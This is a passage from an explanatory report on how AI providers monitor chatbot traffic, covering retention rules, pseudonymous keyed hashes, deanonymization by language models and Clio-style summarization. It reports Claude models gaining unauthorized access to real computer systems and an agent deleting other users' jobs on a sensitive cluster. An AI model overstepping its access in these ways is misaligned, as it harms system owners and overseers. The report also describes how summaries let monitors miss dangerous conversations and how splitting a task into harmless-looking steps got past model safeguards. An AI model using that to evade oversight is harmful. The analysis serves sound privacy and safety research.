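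Forrester raised the more speculative worry that safety monitoring and government access were becoming closely related. It noted that the 30-day period matched one in a White House executive order about sharing new models with the government before their release. The connection is weak, because early access to a model does not give officials other customers' prompts. Governments can already make ordinary legal requests for stored conversations.

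In a mid-August risk report, Anthropic predicted that customers used to ZDR would dislike the rule, Axios reported. It added that losing those customers could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but called retention essential for stopping attacks that span several requests. On August 19, OpenAI announced that it would continue to offer ZDR and was testing automated checks that run across conversations without showing them to its staff. The early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, according to The Next Web.

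By September 2, Anthropic had partly reversed its decision. It announced a system that would let customers store the monitored data themselves, and until that was ready it allowed eligible customers to use Fable with ZDR. The exemption covers customers' internal business applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it, including in response to misuse. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says the exemption ends on December 31, 2026, for customers who use Fable 5 or 5.1 through its services. The 30-day rule still applies to customers without the exemption.

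The exemption fits poorly with one of the reasons for the rule. Anthropic says some of the misuse it saw involved credentials stolen from large business customers, and that such misuse is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. Large businesses with strict privacy obligations are also the customers most likely to qualify for temporary ZDR. Anthropic had called the safeguard essential only a few weeks before it allowed the exemption. It may think that these customers protect their keys better than others do, or that a few months' risk is acceptable while it builds the new system. It may also have been losing too much business.

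### Has stored history caught anyone?

Both companies say that some dangerous behavior is visible only across several requests. This is very plausible, but published examples are harder to find. The most direct claim is in Anthropic's August risk report, which the security blog ai.rud.is summarizes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic says that attackers have used customers' compromised accounts or keys against those customers' own systems, data or employees, and that it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. The summary gives no details of the individual attacks, so readers cannot tell whether Anthropic needed a month of request history or only a few hours.

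The longer case studies in Anthropic's September misuse report do not settle the matter. Only one, a case of copying Claude's abilities to train another model, involved Fable or the Mythos models, so the June rule played no part in catching the others. The account of the ShinyHunters cases describes the attacks in detail but does not explain what first drew Anthropic's attention to them.

The useful window varies widely across the case studies. One attacker tried to break into about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. A ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A 30-day log would help investigators reconstruct such an attack and warn other victims, but only a check that runs within those three hours could stop it. The case of the stolen key that criminals used for three weeks better supports a long window,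 because the provider had time to notice and act.

The spam network that Tamkin and colleagues found with Clio may still be the best published example of evidence that came from connections between conversations, but finding it may not have required weeks of stored conversations.

Some better-documented cases come from Anthropic's records of its own tests and contractors. In July 2026 the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for an outside evaluator, Anthropic noticed a set that its first search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million stored transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents. Without the old transcripts, Anthropic would probably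 never have learned of the January incident or notified the people it affected.

Stored transcripts also let Anthropic check the consequences of a broken safeguard. From May 2025 to April 2026, its classifiers for biological weapons did not run on about 133 million exchanges with contractors who rate the model's answers. The same fault stopped the system from recording flags. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic later ran a newer model over the transcripts it had kept. Apart from deliberate safety tests, the model flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company nevertheless concluded that other, similar faults were now more likely to exist.

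In another incident, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started more agents, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. It believes this agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but according to ai.rud.is, the company has no monitoring record to confirm this.

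These incidents are good evidence that a provider can learn important things from old conversations, but they do not justify the 30-day rule for customers. The January incident was about seven months old when Anthropic found it, and some of the contractor traffic was older, so a 30-day limit would have deleted much of the data needed for the searches. The incidents also involved no customers' private conversations. If the same reasoning applied to everyone, it would favor keeping all conversations for a year or more, which would be much worse for privacy.

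Without revealing anything about its customers, a provider could test whether keeping conversations for 30 days is justified. It could rerun its detection system on attacks it has already confirmed, using one, seven and 30 days of history, and publish how many attacks it would have caught and how many harmless accounts it would have flagged each time. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published such a comparison.

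## Removing names and other identifiers

Account details, such as an email address, can tie a stored conversation to a person, and so can details in what the user typed. A provider can remove either kind or both.

### One record, four treatments

Suppose the provider has stored two of Daniel's conversations. In the first, he pasted his dismissal letter, which contains his name and phone number and his manager's name, and asked when night guards go off shift. Five days later, he asked in a new chat how long an alarm panel runs on its backup battery. Either question alone has plenty of innocent explanations, but a reviewer who saw both would probably want to look further.

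The mildest treatment deletes names and contact details from the text but leaves the account number on the record. Staff can still connect the conversations, find Daniel and remove a mistaken flag. Detection gets only slightly worse, though the loss can matter in the worst cases. If Daniel had threatened the manager, the police would need her name to warn her, and the software would have deleted it.

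Under a stable pseudonym, Daniel is always user 58213. An analyst can see that the same person asked both questions but has to ask the key holder who that person is. Lifting a mistaken flag from user 58213 doesn't require his name.

If the code changes each day, Daniel is user 58213 on the night he asks about the guards and user 90417 when he asks about the alarm. Analysts can still notice someone who sends hundreds of versions of a jailbreak in one afternoon, but they can't connect the steps of a project spread over many days. The user whose ten weak signals added up to 80 points on day 22 would never have more than 10 points under any one code.

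The most drastic option is to remove every link to the account. Nobody can then connect the two conversations unless the text reveals the connection. If Daniel appeals against a flag or asks the provider to delete his chats, the provider can't tell which ones are his. A mistaken flag can't get him banned either, because it is no longer linked to an account.

| Treatment | Connect the two conversations? | Find Daniel in an emergency? | Correct a mistake? |
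|---|---|---|---|
| Names deleted from the text, account number kept | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stable pseudonym | Yes | Through the key holder | Yes |
| Pseudonym that changes daily | Only through the key holder | Through the key holder, if the key for that day still exists | One day at a time, or through the key holder |
| No link to the account | Only if the text reveals it | Only by detective work on the text | No |

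### How a keyed hash works

Providers can make pseudonyms with a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same output, and nobody can run the function backward. Daniel's email address would therefore always produce the same code, and the code would appear to contain no information about him.

But anyone can run the function forward. An attacker with a list of real email addresses, perhaps from an old data breach, can hash each one and look for Daniel's code among the results. At a billion guesses a second, a list of five billion addresses would take five seconds. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, warned companies in 2024 that hashed data is not anonymous. They noted that a computer can reverse the hash of a Social Security number in seconds by trying every possible number.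 In a 2022 case, the agency alleged that BetterHelp, an online counseling service, had sent Facebook its users' hashed email addresses, knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing. Facebook allegedly learned who was seeking therapy and used this to target advertisements.

A keyed hash, also called a message authentication code, prevents this kind of guessing by adding a secret:

1. The provider generates a long random number, the key, and stores it away from the conversations.
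2. When Daniel starts a conversation, a separate system feeds the key and his email address into the hash function together.
3. The system puts the resulting code on the record in place of the address.
4. The next time he writes, the same key and address give the same code, so his records stay linked.

For a pseudonym that changes daily, the system also feeds in the date. If *H* is the hash function and *k* the key, the two codes are

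$$c_{\text{stable}} = H(k,\ \text{email}) \qquad c_{\text{daily}} = H(k,\ \text{email},\ \text{date})$$

Without the key, an attacker can't test a guess, because hashing Daniel's address alone gives a different result. Guessing the key is also impractical if it is long enough. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years.

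The key holder can find the code for a person or the person behind a code. If Daniel appeals, the holder computes his code from his address in one step and finds his records. In an emergency, the holder starts with a code and has to hash each account's address until one matches, which would take about a second for 1.2 billion accounts at the same speed. Some organizations instead keep a table that matches codes to people. *Pseudonymisation Techniques and Best Practices*, a 2019 technical guide, also covers codes from counters and random number generators. These codes have no mathematical relation to the person, so they need such a table.

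These methods protect users only from people who don't have the key. In the consultation version of its *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, requires organizations to keep keys and tables separate from the people who work with the coded data. The two sides may be departments of the same company. The EDPB (2025) also describes a stricter arrangement for medical research, in which a data center supplies coded records to researchers and a separate trust center holds the means to match the codes. If the researchers discover a risk to a patient, the trust center reverses the code and the hospital contacts the patient. A chatbot provider could use a similar separation for emergencies, with rules on when the key holder may act. The codes would still not protect users from an intruder who copies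 the key along with the conversations.

### When the provider sees only a developer's code

Many people use a model through another company's app, and the model's provider may never receive their names. If Daniel had used a legal advice app built on an OpenAI model, the app's developer would know his email address. OpenAI would receive his text under the developer's account, where it could be mixed with text from thousands of other people.

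OpenAI therefore asks developers to send a "safety identifier", a code unique to each user, with every request. According to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, developers should hash the username or email address to avoid sending identifying information. For someone who hasn't logged in, the developer can send a session code instead, which links even less of a returning user's activity than a daily pseudonym does. The identifier is recommended but not required. It doesn't carry over automatically between OpenAI's interfaces, so a developer who forgets to send it in one of them splits the user's record.

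Developers have a strong reason to supply codes for their users. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that the company may temporarily cut off a whole organization if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds and the organization has not supplied these codes. If it has, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Anthropic also lets developers choose whether to send identifiers, and its *API Safeguards Tools* tells them to hash any they send.

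Mistakes can be hard to correct under these systems. Customers who lose access over suspected cybersecurity misuse can ask OpenAI to restore it before a seven-day period ends. But OpenAI's *Safety checks*, which covers blocks for suspicious biology and chemistry, states that the company currently cannot unblock an individual identifier. The developer could give a wrongly blocked student a new code, but a guilty user would get around the block the same way, and OpenAI asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

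In an emergency, the provider has to go through the developer. OpenAI's *Safety* reference for programmers describes a notice that contains the user's code, a warning or deactivation, and sometimes a reason. The developer can look up the code and find Daniel, but a two-person company may not read the notice until Monday. Some requests also pass through an intermediary such as OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many providers' models. According to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*, it combines the developer's code into a new hashed identity before passing it on, so the provider would need help from two companies to find the user. A dishonest developer can defeat the system by inventing a new code for every request, although the provider can still act against the developer's account.

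OpenAI's advice to hash an email address doesn't mention a key. If a developer uses a plain hash, anyone with a list of addresses can reverse it, and OpenAI has the addresses of many ChatGPT users. Two apps that hash the same address with the same function would send the same code, so a provider could recognize one person in both. That would help it detect an attacker who spreads work over several apps, but it would also link a harmless user's legal questions in one app to their medical questions in another. A keyed hash with a different key for each developer prevents this, as does a random code, which Anthropic lists as an acceptable option for its own user field.

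### Finding people from what they wrote

Even a perfect pseudonym leaves the conversation readable. Daniel's dismissal letter describes his job, the depot and the date he was dismissed, so a former colleague could recognize him without his name. Until recently, a stranger would have needed hours to identify him. Several studies in 2026 found that language models with web search can do it in minutes.

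*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. All of them had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A model summarized each person's posts, and the researchers removed names, account handles and links from the summary. An AI agent then searched the web for the person described. It named the right person in 226 cases (67%) and the wrong person in 25, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

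In a larger test, the researchers searched about 89,000 Hacker News users for the accounts matching 987 LinkedIn profiles. Their system extracted personal details from the posts, searched for similar profiles, compared the best candidates and gave each match a confidence score. When it accepted only its most confident matches, it found 45.1% of the accounts with 99% precision, while an older statistical method found 0.1%.

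In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later part, at least a year apart, and tried to match the parts among 10,000 candidates. They matched about a third of the users at 99% precision. Changing a user's code therefore doesn't reliably stop an outsider from connecting the records, though these users had written far more than most people type into a chatbot in a day. The amount of text makes a large difference. When the researchers tried to match people by the films they discussed in different Reddit communities, they succeeded for 3.1% of those whose comments shared one film and 48.1% of those whose comments shared ten or more, at 90% precision. A pseudonym that stays the same lets an outsider, as well as the safety team, see a user's details together.

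These success rates probably overstate the risk to an average user, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, because people who publicly link their accounts may care less about anonymity. The researchers also estimate that their method would still find 9% of the identifiable users at 90% precision if only one user in 10,000 had a match. That estimate is weak because such precision would require the system to wrongly name at most about one in a million of the users without a match, and the experiment included only 5,000 of them.

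The studies whose data most resemble chatbot conversations use interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025. An AI interviewer had asked 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, how they used AI at work, and Anthropic had removed some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected 24 interviews in which scientists discussed published work and had a model with web search look for the publications. The model found the correct publications for six interviews, including some single-author dissertations. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. The models' safeguards didn't prevent this, because Li divided the job into harmless-looking steps, such as finding a paper on a given subject.

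Lermen and colleagues later identified nine scientists from 33 of the same interviews and gave two other answers that appeared to be wrong. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches, or 3.4%. This rate is much lower, partly because most of the interviewees were not scientists and had no papers to find. Nobody outside Anthropic can check these figures properly because the real names are not public.

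Anthropic told Li that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and that it regarded the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interviewer had assured people in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them, so they may well have expected more protection.

To test models against known answers, Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and had public web pages. The five best model setups identified 47% to 48% of these people. When the six strongest setups with web search marked an answer as highly confident, it was correct 89% to 97% of the time, so an attacker can discard most of the wrong guesses by keeping only those answers. Three of the models also identified 15% to 28% of the people without searching, from what they had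 learned in training.

Wen and Li then tested ways to protect the text, using 143 interviews that at least one setup had identified.

| Change to the interview | Average share identified by 12 setups |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Names of people, places and organizations masked by standard software | 62.0% |
| Masked, then paraphrased | 45.9% |
| Risky passages removed by a model trained on earlier attacks | 35.1% |
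| True details replaced with plausible false ones | 34.2% |

After the standard masking, at least one setup still identified 85.3% of the people. The software looks for names, but a job, a project and a span of years can together identify one person without a name. The stronger methods remove such combinations, which are often the facts a safety reviewer needs. For Daniel, these would include the depot, the night shift and the recent dismissal. Replacing them with false details would be worse, because a reviewer might send a warning to the wrong depot.

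### What removal still protects

Thoroughly removing identifiers can therefore make it harder for a provider's safety staff to find Daniel than for a determined stranger who has obtained the text. The stranger can search freely, but the staff have to follow the company's rules and are not allowed to search the web for a user's identity.

A provider without a key could run the same kind of search in an emergency, but the search would be less reliable. A key gives the right account every time, though the account may be stolen or registered under a false name. The Hacker News agent gave no answer for about a quarter of its targets and was wrong about one in ten of the people it named. In the interview study, when a model had found the right name in its search results but did not choose it, it named some other specific person 82% of the time. In an emergency, an error like this could send the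 police to an innocent person's home.

Under the EDPB's guidelines, an organization deciding whether data is anonymous has to consider everything in a record, including the text left after identifiers are removed, and what public posts could reveal about it. Deleting the key that links codes to people doesn't by itself make the data anonymous. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data* reports that the EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that coded data might not count as personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. A provider that receives only a developer's codes for its users might try to rely on this ruling, but that is harder when a search costing less than a dollar can sometimes identify the author of a conversation.

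Removing identifiers still protects people from anyone who won't make the effort to re-identify them. An employee who is curious about a former partner can't type in a name and read the chats. A thief who copies the log can't immediately email everyone in it a blackmail demand. Trying to identify who wrote the 20 million conversations that OpenAI had to give the newspapers' lawyers could cost as much as $10 million, at up to 50 cents a search, and most searches would probably fail. Someone looking for one particular person would pay far less, because they could first search the text for an employer or a town.

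This protection may weaken after a leak, because a thief can keep the text and try again with better models. On the 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 42% of the people when it could search the web. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified up to 95%.

For conversations that a safety team may need, a stable pseudonym with a separately held key gives most of this protection and weakens detection only a little. Removing the link altogether would also protect Daniel if someone stole the key, but the provider could no longer connect his two questions or find him, and the dismissal letter would still be in the log. Removing the link makes more sense for research samples, where nobody needs to find a user.

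## Reading summaries instead of conversations

Removing names leaves the rest of a conversation readable. A provider can go further and show its staff only a short, model-written description of each conversation or of a group of similar ones. Reviewers would then probably never learn about Daniel's antidepressant or his employer's delivery figures, but they might not see his question about the guards either.

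The best-documented system of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights.

### How Clio sorts conversations

Tamkin and colleagues describe the 2024 version, which works in six steps:

1. A small model reads each conversation and answers questions about it, such as what the user asked for overall. If the answer is free text, the prompt tells the model to leave out identifying information and all proper nouns, and to write at most two sentences.
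2. Another model turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into *k* clusters.
4. A larger model reads 50 random summaries from each cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a title of up to ten words and a two-sentence description.
5. A model rates each description for privacy, and the system removes any cluster whose description contains private information. The research version also drops small clusters.
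6. A model groups related clusters under broader titles and repeats this until only a few dozen remain at the top. An analyst can start at "Writing assistance" and work down to "Assistance writing a dark comedy".

K-means starts with *k* points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its embeddings, and repeats until the assignments settle. Each round reduces the total squared distance between the embeddings and the centers of their clusters:

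$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \sum_{x \in C_j} \lVert x - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

Here *C<sub>j</sub>* is the set of embeddings in cluster *j* and *μ<sub>j</sub>* is their average. Every conversation has to go into some cluster, even if it resembles nothing else in the data. Anthropic keeps its values of *k* secret because an attacker could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

A single dangerous conversation can disappear at several points. The embedding comes from the summary, so later steps can't recover anything the summary left out. In a cluster of 1,000 conversations, the model writing the title has a 95% chance of never reading the summary of the dangerous one. Even if it does, its instructions are to write a title that reflects most of the cluster rather than one or two members.

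The process is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running it on 100,000 conversations costs about $49, nearly all of it for the first step. At that price, a provider could summarize 500 million conversations a day for about $244,000.

### What the 2024 tests measured

To test whether Clio could recover known topics, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 topics. Clio placed 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a second set, covering 18 harmful topics, it placed 84% correctly. Some of these topics overlapped, and the researchers think Claude's tendency to avoid such material explains part of the drop.

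This test measures how accurately Clio sorts conversations by subject. When a user asks about making illegal drugs, Clio is scored as correct for putting the conversation under illegal drugs, whether they are curious or already have a laboratory.

Another test measured more directly whether warning signs survive. Staff compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The figure was 98% for the half that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged. Most errors occurred in long conversations on several subjects, where the summary omitted some of the requests. Encouragingly, it usually kept the more harmful ones. But a summary can accurately reflect a conversation and still omit the date of an attack. A classifier had also already recognized all the flagged conversations as possibly harmful, so we can learn little from them about the ones that classifiers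 miss.

Clio did very well on privacy. In the audit of 5,000 conversations, a model judged that private information appeared in about 10% of the original conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries produced by the first step, and none of the final cluster descriptions. The model had correctly classified about 98% of 1,237 test examples.

These results are two years old. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns researchers that the accuracy figures apply only to questions about a conversation's topic, not to judgments about behavior or emotions. It also estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, as Daniel's does, although each conversation gets only one description.

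None of the 2024 tests hid one dangerous conversation among ordinary ones and checked whether its summary still looked dangerous.

### Two conversations with the same summary

Suppose a graduate student writing a thesis about crowd safety asks a chatbot how large venues decide which visitors to search and when the lines at the entrances are longest. Another user asks the same questions about an arena he names. He never mentions hurting anyone, but he gives the date of a concert there and says that he has visited twice this week and that everything is ready.

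A model following Clio's instructions could summarize both conversations as "The user asked how large venues choose which visitors to search and when entrance lines are longest."

| Detail in the second conversation | Why the summary might omit it |
|---|---|
| The name of the arena | The prompt forbids locations and proper nouns |
| The date of the concert | It could identify the event |
| The two visits | They describe what the user did, not what he asked for |
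| "Everything is ready" | It isn't a request either, and the model has only two sentences |

Maya's thesis could disappear from her summary for the same reasons, and with it the best evidence that she is harmless. This may not happen, because Clio's prompt also tells the model to be specific about potentially harmful conversations, and a careful summary might well include the man's preparations. But if the two summaries are identical, no reviewer can tell the users apart by reading them. A reviewer who opens the man's conversation because of his summary also has to open Maya's, and those of all the event planners and novelists who asked the same thing.

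In the two-stage system described earlier, on a day with ten dangerous conversations, the stronger model forwarded about 9.4 of them because it read the full text. If it read summaries instead, and they left out the decisive details in 20% of the dangerous cases (a figure chosen only for illustration), it would forward about 7.5 and miss nearly 700 more cases a year. Replacing the model with a better one wouldn't help much, because the details would already be gone.

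A better prompt could prevent some of this loss. The model could replace the arena's name with "a specific venue" and the date with "an upcoming event", and note that the user described preparations as complete. This summary would identify nobody, and a reviewer would immediately see the difference from Maya's thesis. The provider would still need the original conversation to warn the arena.

### Scoring the full conversation

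A provider can also have a model read the full conversation, rate how serious it is, and attach the rating to the summary. Clio's concern ratings, which run from 1 to 5, are a version of this. A 4 means a conversation likely needs review, and a 5 covers explicit threats. The instructions to omit private details don't apply at this step, because a single digit can't contain anyone's name. Maya's conversation might get a 1 and the man's a 4, even if their summaries are identical.

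The score reveals very little of what a user wrote, because a choice among five values carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information. But a mistaken 5 can still harm an innocent user, because it marks that person as a possible threat and gives no reason that a reviewer could check.

For the 200 conversations that staff reviewed, the model's scores and the human ones had a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean both put the conversations in the same order. Much of that agreement may come from how easy it is to tell flagged conversations from ordinary ones, since the sample contained equal numbers of each. Telling a 3 from a 4 is harder and matters more to a reviewer deciding which conversations to open.

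The comparison of these scores with Anthropic's safety classifiers covered 500,000 conversations. The correlation across clusters was 0.71, so either measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other. Agreement on single conversations is probably lower, because averaging over a cluster cancels out many individual errors.

Anthropic learned from the disagreements where to look for gaps in its classifiers. Besides the role-play cluster with its 31% flag rate, they included a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, where the classifiers had flagged 60% of conversations. Some of the unflagged conversations in these two clusters may have been acceptable. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

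Cluster averages don't help find one dangerous person. If a cluster contains 999 conversations with a score of 1 and one with a score of 5, its average is 1.004. The chart that Tamkin and colleagues used to compare the two measures left out every cluster that averaged less than 1.75. To find the man who asked about the arena, a provider has to look for the highest individual scores. The score then works like any other classifier and has the same problem of false flags.

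When Anthropic rechecked the contractor conversations that its biology classifiers had failed to cover, it used a model to score their full text. According to The Next Web, the model first marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and most of the rest from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen safety tests. People therefore had to read only 92 transcripts, and they read the transcripts themselves instead of summaries. But the messages came from contractors and staff at work, so Anthropic had less privacy to protect than it would with customers.

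### Summaries of summaries

Clio looks for patterns across many users. After Anthropic gave Claude the ability to operate a computer desktop in October 2024, it built a different system to examine what one user does over many requests. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. A single click looks the same whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm, which fakes clicks to defraud advertisers.

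The system first summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words). The original can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, as well as images. The summary covers what the user wanted and any real-world effects. A model then reads up to several hundred summaries, usually all from the same user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report assigns a level of harm and cites particular interactions, which a reviewer can open to check the report.

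The prompt lists known kinds of harm and includes an instruction to flag anything else that is plainly harmful. This worked at least once, when the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which weren't on the list. A system that can detect unexpected dangers has an advantage over a classifier trained on a fixed set of harms.

Staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough for judging harm and 98% complete enough. The completeness rating is better evidence than Clio's accuracy figure because staff checked whether the summary had left out anything important. But the rating covers only the first stage.

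For the second stage, Sumers and colleagues compared the system's harm ratings with human reviewers' judgments but don't give the resulting detection rate. Reviewers read the report first and opened the underlying prompts only if they agreed that it pointed to a possible violation, so a case would have counted as harmless if the report left out the harm. Apart from known testers' activity, the most harmful behavior the system found was a limited amount of advertising spam, which is little evidence of how it would perform on a planned attack.

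Later work has reused or refined the technique without settling this. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapted it to study how AI agents change during training. That version reduced each record from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000, keeping far more detail than Anthropic's summaries. *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (2026) proposes measuring what layered summaries lose with multiple-choice questions about the original at different levels of detail. Its experiments use long reading passages, but a provider could ask similar questions about chats, such as whether the user named a target or had started preparing.

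Anthropic gives these summaries the same access restrictions as the conversations they describe. It therefore treats them as a way to direct reviewers to the right material and does not claim that they are anonymous.

### Private details that survive

Summaries can also reveal information they were supposed to hide. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested this with planted strings called canaries. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics and gave each conversation a 60% chance of containing a canary, such as a fake email address, a phone number or an unusual phrase. Software sorted the conversations into 54 clusters and described each cluster by quoting examples from it. Mehta then searched the descriptions for exact copies of the canaries.

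Of the 52 clusters that contained canaries, 50 leaked at least one. But each description quoted only a few conversations, so only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings leaked (2.8%), and any one person's chance of exposure was small.

When Mehta published only clusters of at least 25 conversations and automatically deleted strings that looked like contact details, nothing leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. This result is weaker than it sounds because the deletion software also had patterns for recognizing the canaries. The test counts only exact copies, so it would have missed a description like "the night-shift dispatcher who was dismissed in March". The test does give a strong reason not to quote users in summaries, which Clio doesn't do.

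*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested paraphrased summaries on a local copy of Clio, using invented medical chats. Models from four families, including the small Claude model that Anthropic used in 2024, often left ages, genders, symptoms and diseases in summaries of single conversations. This is partly a problem with the task itself, because a summary of a question about a disease has almost nothing to report if it omits the disease. The paper also showed that an attacker who planted specially written chats could sometimes get a target's disease into a cluster description.

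Anthropic considers that attack possible in principle but far too difficult to be worthwhile, partly because an attacker wouldn't know when to plant the chats. Before Anthropic published cluster descriptions from three outside studies in August 2026, it gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from them. The researchers identified no one, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source tool through distinctive phrases in the cluster's description. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't cover attackers who can plant conversations.

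A description of thousands of conversations therefore seems to protect users fairly well against ordinary snooping. But a reviewer looking for rare dangerous misuse needs summaries of individual conversations, which protect users much less.

### When to open the original

A reviewer who sees only summaries learns less about innocent people and reads much less distressing material. But a summary may not be enough to base an important decision on. Suppose the summary of Daniel's conversation reads "After being dismissed, the user asked when guards at a former employer's depot go off shift." Every word is correct, but the reviewer can't see that Daniel had spent the evening on a legal claim, for which he might need a witness. He therefore looks considerably more dangerous in the summary than in the full conversation.

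Anthropic warns in its appendix for outside researchers that its own cluster descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the prompt is slightly weighted toward labels that clearly describe harmful behavior, and partly because Claude tends to name a problem even when it is minor. For example, Claude may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". In the outside studies, Anthropic found that a badly worded question could put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the original conversations. These errors are tolerable in research on how people use chatbots, but it would be indefensible to ban someone or call the police on the basis of descriptions that may contain them.

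Anthropic uses Clio's clusters as leads in its safety work. Before the 2024 US elections, it had a model select conversations about politics and voting, ran Clio on them and had staff review the clusters. Some clusters led to further runs and limited reading of individual conversations. Anthropic removed accounts that had broken its rules, mostly by producing campaign material. The company reported that it took no automated action based on clusters alone.

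Used this way, summaries can spare many people from review with a modest loss in detection. In the running example, reviewers receive about nine dangerous conversations and 500 harmless ones a day. Suppose each arrives as a summary with a score based on the full text, and reviewers dismiss 400 of the harmless ones without opening them, along with 5% of the dangerous ones. Reviewers would then read about 146,000 fewer innocent people's conversations a year, and the provider would miss about 170 more dangerous ones, or one for every 850 people spared. A provider that found this unacceptable could require reviewers to open every conversation with a top score and rely on summaries only for the rest.

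The provider would also need to measure how often its reviewers wrongly dismiss a summary. Sumers and colleagues had reviewers read a random sample of a user's prompts as well as the cited ones, which can expose errors in a report that someone already finds suspicious. Sampling the dismissed cases would be slow. If the provider opened one in 100 of them, it would find a wrongly dismissed case about every seven months.

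Planted test cases would give an answer much sooner. Researchers could reverse Mehta's method by hiding invented dangerous conversations among the real ones and counting how many still look dangerous after a model summarizes them. The most informative test cases would be pairs like Maya and the man at the arena, where both conversations contain the same questions but only one contains the warning signs.

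## Hiding groups below a minimum size

Even a summary without names can identify someone if nobody else had a similar conversation. Clio's research version therefore drops every cluster below a minimum number of accounts or conversations. This minimum, called an aggregation threshold, protects people whose conversations are unusual, but it also hides rare dangerous misuse from analysts.

### k-anonymity

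The idea behind these minimums comes from work on medical records. *k-anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) describes how a Massachusetts agency gave researchers the insurance records of about 135,000 state employees and their families, believing the records were anonymous. Sweeney bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20. Six people on it had Governor William Weld's date of birth, three of them were men, and only Weld lived in his ZIP code, so she could pick out his medical records. She estimated from the 1990 census that ZIP code, sex and date of birth were probably enough to single out 87% of Americans.

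Details like these, which someone could match against outside data, are called quasi-identifiers. A table is *k*-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it appears in at least *k* rows:

$$n(q) \ge k \quad \text{for every combination } q \text{ in the table}$$

where *n(q)* is the number of rows with that combination. To reach the required *k*, the owner of the data can make details less precise, for instance by replacing a date of birth with a year, or delete the rows that still stand out.

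Sweeney gives an example with eleven patients and *k* = 2. Each combination of race, birth year, sex and shortened ZIP code appears at least twice, but both women in one pair have hypertension. Anyone who knows that a neighbor is one of the two learns her diagnosis without knowing which row is hers. A later refinement called *l*-diversity requires the diagnoses within each group to vary.

Software forms clusters by grouping similar conversations, so a minimum size doesn't hide what the people in a cluster have in common. Everyone in a cluster titled "Advice on living with HIV" asked about living with HIV, whether it contains 50 people or 50,000. They have privacy only as long as nobody can tell who is in the cluster.

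Tamkin and colleagues explain that formal guarantees such as k-anonymity are hard to apply to Clio because it produces detailed written descriptions. A computer can count the rows that share a ZIP code and a birth year, but any phrase in a written description might come from a single conversation. The description of a 60-person cluster about unfair dismissal could mention a night shift at a freight depot, a detail that fits only Daniel. The threshold guarantees only that the group contains enough accounts, so Clio relies on its instructions and its final automated check to keep out such phrases.

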